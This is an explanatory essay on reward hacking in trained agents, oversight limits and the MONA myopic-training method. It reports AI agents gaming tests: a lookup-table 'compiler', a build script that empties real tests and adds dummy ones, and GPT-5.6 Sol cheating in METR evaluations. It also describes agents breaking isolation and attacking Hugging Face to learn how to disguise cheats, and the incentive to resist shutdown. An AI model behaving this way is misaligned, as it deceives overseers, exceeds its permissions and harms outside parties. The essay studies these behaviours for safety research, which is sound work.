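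The commenter under their post sketched how debate might work on a long chain of reasoning. A person sees the problem, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps. AI debaters then argue over which step is better, and might point out that one step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier. The person marks down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one. The commenter thought this fairly safe for agents below superhuman ability and reasoning under a million tokens. Beyond that, the person might become too confused for their choices to reflect the quality of the work.

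Researchers had not solved the problem by 2026, and Wang and colleagues still count scalable oversight as an open challenge. They also warn that when an evaluator and an agent adapt to each other, they can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Assistants also have limits. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven AI monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

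Chen and colleagues describe a partial success, a healthcare system in which AI agents check work in tiers modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. The lower tiers caught up to 24% of individual agents' errors before these could affect a patient, and removing those tiers reduced safety more than any other change the developers tested. However, the agents made these errors in their ordinary work, and the system may be worse at catching errors that training has selected because they get past it. Wen and colleagues similarly observed in 2024 that most work on assisted evaluation had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

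Assistance must also require little enough human attention to be practical. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. An agent's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human attention it will need.

Farquhar and colleagues want designers to combine scalable oversight with MONA, because people using MONA still have to judge single steps. But they think that every oversight method proposed so far works only up to a point, and that this may be unavoidable. Their argument requires only that training sometimes finds strategies faster than assistance helps people understand them, even if assisted evaluation usually works.

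### Correcting the reward after the fact

The usual remedy for reward hacking is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward function so that the behaviour no longer scores well. Farquhar and colleagues called this patching and considered it a reasonable strategy for the systems of early 2025. It works only if someone can detect the fault and designers can fix it and replace the agent before serious harm occurs.

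Detection requires an overseer to recognize a bad attempt, and sometimes to work out which part of it went wrong. The overseer also has to look at the right attempt. If a hack appears in one episode out of a thousand and someone reviews 100 episodes at random, the chance that the sample includes the hack is only

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Reviewing 3,000 episodes would raise this to 95%, but if each episode is 100,000 tokens long, that means reading 300 million tokens. A larger sample also doesn't help if the reviewer wouldn't recognize the hack.

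Once someone has found the fault, designers must remove the incentive without spoiling the agent's useful behaviour or creating a new problem. In the coding task, for example, the length penalty that discouraged hard-coding also gave the agent a reason to write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues think fixes may be manageable as long as the overseer can tell good attempts from bad ones. If designers instead train against an imperfect detector, the agent may learn to continue the behaviour while hiding it from the detector.

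Designers then have to switch off the old agent and install the corrected one. That is easy for a chatbot, but harder for an agent in the middle of a complex task that has to run continuously, such as balancing a power grid. An agent might also have an incentive to resist being switched off, since it can't earn reward or pursue a goal afterwards. The problem of building agents that accept correction is called corrigibility. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought it safe to assume that designers could replace existing and near-term systems, but not necessarily later ones.

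How long people have to correct a flawed reward depends on what the agent controls. A boat in a video game can circle a lagoon for months without hurting anyone. An agent with access to a company's payments could cause a large loss on the first day, and correcting the reward afterward would not recover the money.

Some remedies do not require anyone to detect the hack. Developers often penalize a policy for moving too far from its starting point, or stop training early. They can also forbid risky actions, such as permanently deleting files. Farquhar and colleagues object that the distance between two policies has no direct connection to how dangerous the new one is or how hard it is to supervise, and that an agent in the real world can usually reach the same outcome in many ways. The penalty is also hard to set, because it must be strong enough to prevent the hack but weak enough to let the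 agent learn something useful. Designers who can't recognize the hack have no direct way to tell when the penalty is strong enough.

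## Reward hacking by agents on long software tasks

Farquhar and colleagues showed that ordinary RL can teach a multi-step hack in an environment built to contain one. Several studies from 2026 record how agents cheat during hours of work on large software projects where nobody has planted a hack. Each case needs separate evidence on whether the agent cheated, whether the cheat needed several steps, and whether training had rewarded it. Benchmark runs can show that an agent cheated and sometimes that the cheat needed several steps, but they can't show what training rewarded because they don't train the model.

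### Visible and held-out tests

Developers who delegate a large program to an agent often can't read all the code, so they rely on automatic tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such tests can overstate a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

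The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that it can run while it works. These tests check one feature at a time. A held-out set, which the agent never sees, combines the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. The gap is

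$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passes. The specification already calls for the combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets, so an agent could reach a gap of zero on every task.

The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode, using several models with OpenCode. Nearly all the combinations scored close to full marks on the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. In the 100-point case, a program passed all the visible tests and failed all the held-out ones.

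The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

More capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and held-out tests, though even the strongest had a gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Strong and weak models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the strong ones did better on the held-out tests.

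### What a large gap can mean

A gap between visible and held-out scores shows that the visible tests overstated how well the program works, which can happen without cheating. On one task, Codex had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to generate the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" only looked up each program's stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure that managed the run selected this version because its visible score was higher.

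On the database task, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece passed its own tests. But the pieces didn't share information about the joined tables, so queries that combined features failed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate hacking. When they classified the programs, failures to combine features were much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare.

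If the visible score is the reward, the database still fits the definition of reward hacking, which doesn't require intent. It may also have been the best program the agent could write. To separate the two explanations, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do better when the visible tests covered combined features. But the gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Some of the gap's growth with code size therefore probably reflects difficulty, since larger programs have more parts that must work together.

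Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of this gap came from invalid programs that the compiler wrongly accepted, an error the original suite did not test for. Nobody had developed the compiler against SpecBench, so the gap could not have come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests. It was also much smaller than the median gap of 55 points for unsupervised agents on the same task, although the compiler was longer than any reference solution in the benchmark.

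### Longer runs without longer plans

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, varied the length of the run instead of the size of the program. Agents spent up to 100 rounds trying to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast each program ran by itself, and the held-out score measured how fast a complete AI model trained with the program. The gap between success on the visible and held-out measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100.

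This is fairly direct evidence that more optimization leads to more hacking, but the hacks themselves need not have become longer. The researchers point out that a single edit can introduce an exploit, for example by tailoring the program to a few input sizes. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one exploit in $n$ edits is

$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is about 10% for 10 edits and 63% for 100. If the search keeps whichever version scores highest, one such edit may be enough. Hacking would then increase with the length of the run even if every hack took a single step.

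Asking the agents to review their own run for hacking after each improvement in the visible score reduced the hacking rate on these tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, the same kind of review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Exploit attempts in SWE-Marathon

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate cheating on even longer tasks. The 20 tasks in their benchmark include building a chat service and translating Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers, into another programming language. They estimate that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, while agents had 2 to 10 hours. They tested 13 combinations of model and agent software, with five attempts per task, or 1,300 attempts in total. Every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts.

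A language model helped audit the record of each attempt at a task, including the submitted files and test results, and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant that the agent had taken some step towards an exploit, such as probing the program that checks its work. A score of at least 0.85 meant that the submission contained a deliberate way around the checks. By these thresholds, agents attempted an exploit in 179 cases (13.8%) and submitted one in 132 (10.2%). They attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks and submitted them on 10, but no exploit that the audit identified earned any reward.

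To achieve this, the benchmark's developers used adversarial agents to search for weaknesses before release, and they fixed 12 exploits. Many tasks also include checks for tampering. The developers cite a separate study that found exploitable checks in over 15% of tasks across five other benchmarks, so similar attempts might succeed elsewhere. The audit can miss exploits that leave no trace. A hack that got past both the checks and the audit would look like a legitimate success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

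| Model | Attempts audited | Submitted an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 200 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 0.0% |

SpecBench found that stronger models have smaller gaps, but this pattern does not fully hold for deliberate exploits. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits about 50 times as often as Claude Opus 4.7, and a difference in programming ability is unlikely to explain this. A better programmer should leave fewer accidental faults, but may also be better at finding ways to fool a test.

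Reward hacking also seems to depend on the agent software. In an analysis of failed attempts on ten of the tasks, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures when it ran in Terminus 2, a simple open-source system, and 24% in Codex.

SWE-Marathon has no short tasks for comparison, so it can't show that hacking increases with task length. Desai and colleagues give some reasons to expect an increase. Agents have hours to look for weaknesses, and large projects need several kinds of checks, any of which an agent might attack. Cheating can also save a lot of work. The exploit attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts on the same task, so if an honest attempt takes 20 million tokens, an exploit would take 1 to 9 million. The saving might grow with the project, because disabling a test takes about the same effort whether the program should have 1,000 lines or 100,000.

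### How many steps the exploits needed

Several of the exploit attempts in SWE-Marathon took 30 to 40 steps or more. Some of those may have been ordinary exploration or abandoned ideas, so the count doesn't show whether any of the steps depended on each other.

An attempt on the Kubernetes task shows how hard it can be to judge whether a hack is multi-step. The task required at least 3,000 tests to pass and none to fail. After about 25 steps, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro decided that the honest work was infeasible. It wrote a build script to empty the real tests during grading and add 3,005 dummy tests. Neither change would have worked alone, because emptying the real tests would have left too few to reach the minimum, and adding dummy tests would not have stopped the real ones from failing. But the agent could have written both changes in one action, without feedback in between, which would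 make the hack single-step despite the long search that led to it. The benchmark's integrity checks caught the hack.

It is also unclear how many steps the hack with the table of answers in SpecBench took. It had at least two if Codex saw the existing compiler's outputs and then wrote them into the table, but it may have had only one if Codex wrote a single script to do everything.

In another SWE-Marathon attempt, an agent had done substantial honest work on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Around step 1,505, instead of writing one missing component, it decided to add code that recognized the test cases and gave the expected response. The rest of the interpreter also had to work for the submission to pass, but the task required that work anyway, so a hack can be a short part of a long attempt. Researchers could test how much the steps depend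 on each other by having an honest agent take over partway through, as in the replacement test for the loan task, but neither benchmark includes such an experiment.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

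METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate for the model therefore depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
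|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 16-hour task, with three honest successes, four honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 43% if they are discarded and 60% if they count as successes. Only the last figure would suggest a time horizon above 16 hours.

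METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks. This could mean cheating was especially common on long tasks, but METR gives no cheating rates by task length, and the long tasks were probably also harder.

Its two examples look like multi-step hacks, at least in a simple sense. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If the model later used this information, both steps were necessary, because finding it would have gained the model nothing on its own. These plans are still easy for a person to understand, so a hack with several steps isn't necessarily one that people are unable to judge.

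METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

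In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was evaluating them on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, each agent must use a particular security flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in the intended way.

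The agents could soon produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also examine their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. So they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat seem legitimate. They hoped that records at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be learning this rather than stealing answers.

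The agents made an elaborate plan because they believed the scorer would check their transcripts as well as the flags. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not set up the transcript check, so the flags alone would have earned a pass.

The plan was structured as a multi-step hack. The agents thought they needed information about the scorer to disguise a cheat, and that information was useful only if an agent later used it for that purpose. By July 13, when the investigated period ended, they had found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined, so they had attempted a multi-step hack but had not achieved a high return with it.

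Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This is hard to explain as preparation for a later reward, because other agents would benefit. If training scores each agent only on its own episode, it gives no direct credit for the sacrifice. Some of the agents had little to lose, since they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. Agents that joined the attack also reasoned that the research would be broadly useful, and they tended to help their peers.

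Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced this behaviour. OpenAI said separately that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but this doesn't show that the boards increased reward. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it was published, or verify its claims.

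### Evidence from training

To show that training causes a hack, researchers need to follow a model through training or compare it with a similar model trained differently. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed a small language model as it trained on mathematics problems. They planted a loophole in the prompts and measured the true reward in a separate evaluation without it. Under standard reinforcement learning, the reward measured with the loophole rose to about 0.9 within roughly 50 training updates. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to zero after two.

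The researchers then restricted the updates to directions estimated from a short period of training on clean examples. With this restriction, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The loophole and the reward were the same with and without the restriction, so the hack depended on how training changed the model. But the model gave only one reply of up to 512 tokens to each problem, so this was a single-step hack. Deng and colleagues call training over many turns a natural next step and think hacking may be more pronounced there.

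Other studies link training to cheating by agents. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Desai and colleagues cite Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, who found that reasoning models game their instructions more after reinforcement learning. These results make it more plausible that training contributed to the cheating in long software tasks, but they don't establish that it taught agents multi-step plans. Training could instead have reinforced short exploits, or a general habit of looking for them, that agents then carried over to longer tasks.

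The training experiments with more than one step leave a similar gap. The phone-screen agent's hack took only one action, and episodes in the coding and loan tasks had only two steps. None of these studies shows an agent developing a multi-step hack during training on long software projects.

Developers could test whether training on long software tasks makes exploits with interdependent steps more common. They could save copies of a model throughout training and run each copy on the same projects, using held-out tests and an audit of its actions to find exploits. If these exploits became more common, developers could repeat the training with the same rewards but a shorter optimization horizon. This could show whether the increase came from crediting earlier steps for later rewards.

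## Training each step on its own reward and an overseer's forecast

If agents learn multi-step hacks because later rewards train earlier actions, then removing that connection should prevent the hacks, even if the rewards stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with MONA, a training method they published in January 2025. In their coding and loan tasks, MONA differed from ordinary RL only in the optimization horizon, and only the agents trained with ordinary RL learned the hack.

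However, an agent that learned nothing about later consequences would be of little use on most long tasks, so MONA needs another way to teach agents to prepare for the future.

### Two sources of foresight

In the post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish foresight through optimization from foresight through reward. With foresight through optimization, the algorithm credits an action with the rewards that followed it, so training can discover useful preparation that nobody understands. With foresight through reward, an overseer predicts how useful an action will be and includes that prediction in the action's reward, so the agent learns to prepare in ways the overseer expects to help. MONA uses only foresight through reward.

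Myopic training limits which rewards count toward training each step, but not how far ahead the agent can think. Language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, because they imitate text by people who planned what to write. An agent can likewise bring planning habits from its earlier training into myopic training.

### The objective

Ordinary RL favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. Myopic training leaves out the later reward, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. Farquhar and colleagues then add the overseer's approval, so the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

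$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Lindner told Filan that the immediate reward is often zero in the middle of a task, because the agent hasn't achieved anything yet. In that case, the agent's reward for the step comes entirely from the approval.

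Designers don't always need to separate the two terms. In the coding task, the grade for the tests already works as approval, because the tests matter only for the code that comes later.

In the folder example, the agent can sort the files carefully (A), or sort them less carefully and leave itself an answer key (B). Suppose the overseer expects A to be worth 0.60 later and B only 0.30, because B leaves the files in worse order and one of them doesn't seem to belong.

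| Step 1 | Reward | Approval | Score under MONA | Highest return the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.06 |

MONA trains the agent to choose A, even though B leads to the highest return. The overseer does not have to recognize the answer key as a cheat, and the forecasts do not have to be accurate. Both forecasts are too low here, since honest work earns 0.70 after A and 0.60 after B. The agent still learns to choose A unless the approval for B exceeds the approval for A by at least 0.04.

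Under ordinary RL, B scored higher than A once the agent cheated more than 35% of the time after B. Under MONA, B scores 0.36 however often the agent cheats. An agent that reaches the second step with an answer key would still learn to copy it, but this doesn't reinforce the earlier decision to leave the key there. Once the agent reliably chooses A, it has no key to copy.

This depends on the overseer not rating the first steps of a hack above ordinary work. Lindner expects that these steps will usually look strange for the task, so an overseer who doesn't understand them will see no reason to prefer them.

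### The procedure

MONA needs only a small change to a standard training program:

1. Let the agent complete an episode, and record its states, actions and rewards.
2. Split the recording into episodes of one step each.
3. Add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, unless the reward already includes it.
4. Run the usual policy gradient update on the one-step episodes.

The agent still works through the whole task, so it practises later steps in situations that its own earlier steps created. The update needs no new mathematics. In PPO, for example, the critic's error normally includes its estimate of later rewards, $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. When the episode ends after one step, this term is zero, and the error becomes

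$$\delta_t = r_{\text{MONA}} - V(s_t).$$

This formula excludes any reward that comes after the action. For value iteration, the researchers add the approval to the reward and run a single update.

Approval can come from a hand-written rule, a person's rating, a reward model or a language model with a list of principles. Approval can also take much longer than the step itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission a research project on an action's likely consequences, because training can use the answer after the action is taken.

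The overseer should not base the approval on what actually happened next. This rules out step scores computed backwards from the final result. Designers who collect approval after the episode must also hide the recording of later steps from the overseer.

In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, co-author Rohin Shah suggested a small exception for agents that use computers. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and would prevent careless mistakes. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". The overseer can see the history at the next step and should then approve going back. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still able to complete the task.

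### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show which incentives MONA removes. The diagram has a node for each state, action and reward, with arrows from causes to effects. They consider one action at a time and mark the rewards used to train it. According to a criterion from Everitt and colleagues (2021), the agent has an incentive to control a node if a path of arrows leads from the action through that node to a marked reward.

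Let $s_i$ be the state that action $a_i$ produces. Under ordinary RL, every later reward $r_j$ is marked, and a path leads to each of them:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for $a_i$ are marked, and the only paths to them are

$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^I \quad \text{and} \quad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A.$$

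The agent keeps an incentive to control $s_i$ and its current reward and approval, but loses the incentive to control anything later. In the folder example, the answer key affects the reward at step 2 under both methods, but under MONA this reward doesn't train the decision to leave the key there.

An agent could still make its files look better sorted than they are, or attach a persuasive note, to get more approval for the current step. But it gains nothing in training from winning the overseer's trust now in order to get higher approval five steps later.

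The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from which rewards the training objective includes. The result describes only what that objective favours, so a trained agent could still have goals that extend beyond the current step.

A commenter under the post compared the steps of a MONA agent to successive generations in an economic model. Each generation maximizes its own welfare and can predict what the next will do, but doesn't value the next one's welfare. Generations in such models may undo each other's policies or try to limit their successors' choices. Shah hoped there would be little such conflict, since the overseer is supposed to reward steps that fit a long-term plan, but he thought it could happen with a bad enough overseer.

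### Two limit results

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well MONA can perform. Both assume that training finds the best action in every state. Performance here means the environment's reward, which may differ from the intended objective.

The first result concerns perfect approval. Let $V^*(s')$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from the next state $s'$, and let the approval equal its expected value. MONA then chooses

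$$\arg\max_a \left( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \right).$$

This is the Bellman optimality condition, which defines the best action for the whole remaining episode. A myopic agent with perfect approval therefore follows an optimal policy.

The theorem shows that myopic training doesn't by itself limit performance, and also why perfect foresight can be undesirable when the reward is flawed. In the folder example, the highest later rewards are 0.70 after A and 1.00 after B. If the overseer uses these values as approvals, A scores 0.80 and B scores 1.06, so MONA learns the hack. As Filan pointed out to Lindner, approval equal to the highest later reward makes MONA the same as ordinary RL.

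The second result uses the approval of an expert who may not be optimal. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the expected return when the expert's policy $\pi$ completes the task from state $s$, and let the approval be the expected value of $V_\pi(s')$. MONA then maximizes

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')],$$

which is the expected return from taking action $a$ and letting the expert do the rest. The expert's own action is one of the options, so the best option must satisfy

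$$\max_a Q_\pi(s,a) \ge Q_\pi(s,\pi(s)) = V_\pi(s).$$

Replacing the expert's next action with MONA's choice therefore can't lower the expected return. The same argument applies to each later action in the episode, so the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

Suppose the expert always works honestly at step 2 but chooses between A and B by tossing a coin. The approvals are 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, so an agent trained with MONA always chooses A and then works honestly, for a return of 0.80. An agent that perfectly imitated the expert would average 0.73, the same as the expert.

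This agent avoids the hack because the forecast assumes an honest expert will finish the task. If the expert would cheat after B, MONA would choose B under the same theorem. The theorem therefore guarantees a minimum measured return, but safety depends on the overseer's assumptions about the rest of the task.

### Horizons of several steps

Designers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. A fixed horizon gives full or nearly full weight to the next few rewards and no direct weight to the rest, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually.

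A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues found a counterexample in which the agent makes only one choice, between two paths. The table uses rewards that Lindner gave Filan from memory, which add up to the returns in the paper.

| Path | Three rewards in order | Total after one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
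| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent with a one-step horizon takes the upper path, which is also the best one overall. With a two-step horizon, it takes the lower path and ends up with −91. With three steps, it takes the upper path again.

A short-sighted agent can find a long hack by chance in the same way, if the preparation happens to score well within its horizon. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack, because they think plans that look good but lead to bad results are hard to find by accident. To prove this as a theorem, they would need to assume something about how rare such accidents are. Lindner said they found no set of assumptions they were happy with.

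With horizons of more than one step, rewards beyond an action's horizon can also affect that action indirectly. In a three-step task with a two-step horizon, the reward at step 3 trains the action at step 2. The reward at step 2 trains the action at step 1, but it depends on how the agent has learned to act at step 2, so the reward at step 3 can affect the first action too. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less harmful than optimizing for the whole episode, but they find the effects hard to predict.

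### What the gridworld ablations isolate

An ablation removes or damages one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The gridworld suits ablations well because the researchers could calculate the approval exactly.

Under the environment's rules, approval based on the one-box policy should count against blocking the camera. If the camera sees the first box go in, the episode ends, and a six-move route earns 0.94. If a box blocks the camera, the episode continues, and a policy that refuses to push in a second box loses 0.01 per move until step 50, ending with 0.50. The approval is therefore lower after blocking, although nothing in it refers to tampering.

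In one test of noisy approval, the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.9. Approval for a useful move and a wasted one often differs by only a few hundredths, so errors this large hide the difference. This helps explain why short-horizon agents often failed. Lindner told Filan that the noise did far less damage than he had expected.

Without approval, an agent six moves from the hole gets no useful signal until its horizon reaches six steps. In the 15-step tampering route described earlier, the reward for the second box reaches the blocking move only at a horizon of 11 steps. For these invented routes, an agent without approval would therefore do the task properly at horizons of six to ten steps. With good approval, it could do the task properly with a horizon of one step, which leaves a much larger margin before hacking begins.

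Larger grids lengthened both the intended route and the hack, so the agent needed a longer horizon for either. The overall pattern stayed the same.

The folder example shows why MONA could remove the hack even from an agent that already uses it when training starts. An agent that always chooses B and cheats has a return of 1.06, so ordinary RL gives it no incentive to change. Under MONA, B scores 0.36 and A scores 0.70, so training moves the agent towards A if it still tries A occasionally.

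According to Lindner, MONA also helps exploration because agents find good first steps more easily when those steps earn reward immediately. They then spend more of their training in promising situations, which can reduce the data they need.

### Process supervision

Process supervision also rewards intermediate steps and is easy to confuse with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues credit Uesato and colleagues (2022) with proposing step-level supervision to encourage a good process, and Lightman and colleagues (2023) with studying it further. However, rewarding each step does not set the horizon, so a training program may still add up the step rewards over the episode.

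The meaning of "process supervision" has shifted. Lindner told Filan that the MONA project began as a study of process supervision, and that some people had used the term for exactly what MONA does. By 2025, people who trained reasoning models usually used it to mean rewarding individual steps and optimizing the sum of those rewards. Shah described the source of the feedback and the horizon as two nearly independent choices, which the table combines.

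| Source of the step's score | Training counts only that step | Training counts all later steps too |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of the step, without seeing the outcome | MONA | Process supervision, as most people now use the term |
| The outcome that followed | Approval from a frozen model's results, as in one version of the loan task | Ordinary RL on outcomes |

The experiments in the coding and loan tasks compare the two methods in the top row, at least for the first step.

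In the folder example, the overseer has to judge the steps more accurately when training adds up the rewards. Without discounting, the hack stays optimal unless the approval for A exceeds the approval for B by more than 0.26, the same margin that a penalty on B would need. Approvals of 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B would just be enough. If the overseer gave B a slightly higher approval of 0.40, the hack would return 1.46 and the honest route 1.40. Training with MONA would still favor A, by 0.70 to 0.46.

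Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to MONA in this respect. Developers typically train a chatbot on ratings of single responses, so it has no incentive to accept a low rating now for a higher one later. Lindner suggested extending this to agents on long tasks. Developers might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether it has a good approach, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

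### Approval-directed agents

Training on approval is older than MONA. Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, and Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval used in MONA as a similar concept in a form they could test. In the discussion under their post, Shah said he probably got the idea from Christiano or his blog posts, and also from Jonathan Uesato, who he was fairly sure had got it from Christiano. A commenter said he had heard the proposal from Holden Karnofsky, who he believed had also got it from Christiano.

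Parts of the method also appeared separately in earlier research. Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone (2012), who optimized human feedback myopically, and MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), who found that such feedback often includes foresight. Neither study focused on reward hacking. Shah said the new paper was meant to state the idea more rigorously, distinguish it from other methods called process supervision, and show its benefits in experiments.

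### The cost in good plans

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Suppose the folder agent has a third option, C, converting the data to an unfamiliar format. The overseer gives this a reward of 0.05 and an approval of 0.40, but honest work at step 2 would then earn 0.95, for a total return of 1.00 compared with 0.80 for A. Under MONA, C scores 0.45 and A scores 0.70, so the agent doesn't learn to use the better format.

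The agent could explain the format before the overseer decides. If the explanation raised the approval to 0.70, C would score 0.75 and training would favour it. MONA can therefore teach plans the overseer would not have thought of, as long as the overseer can see their merit. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting agents argue for their actions makes single-step hacks more likely, because an agent can earn approval with a misleading argument.

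Whether this cost is acceptable depends on what the missing plans would have done. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the plans nobody understands are good and bring a gain $g$, while the rest cause harm $h$. Giving them all up is worthwhile on average when

$$qg < (1-q)h.$$

If the harm from a bad plan is 20 times the gain from a good one, this holds unless more than about 95% of the plans are good. If harm and gain are equal, it holds only when most of the plans are bad. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point without numbers, and add that the answer also depends on how likely training is to find each kind of plan.

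AlphaGo's Move 37 is their example of a good plan that MONA might miss. Lindner thought that a single human expert would probably have rated the move too low, but that a team of experts debating it might have approved. To measure the loss, Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and seeing how far the program surpassed the amateur. The second limit result suggests that the program should play at least as well as the amateur if the approval and the training are accurate enough, but gives no estimate of the improvement.

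Lindner expected that good approval could produce agents well above human level, but did not claim they would match the best possible result of ordinary RL with an accurate reward. He hoped they would be good enough for jobs such as automating safety research.

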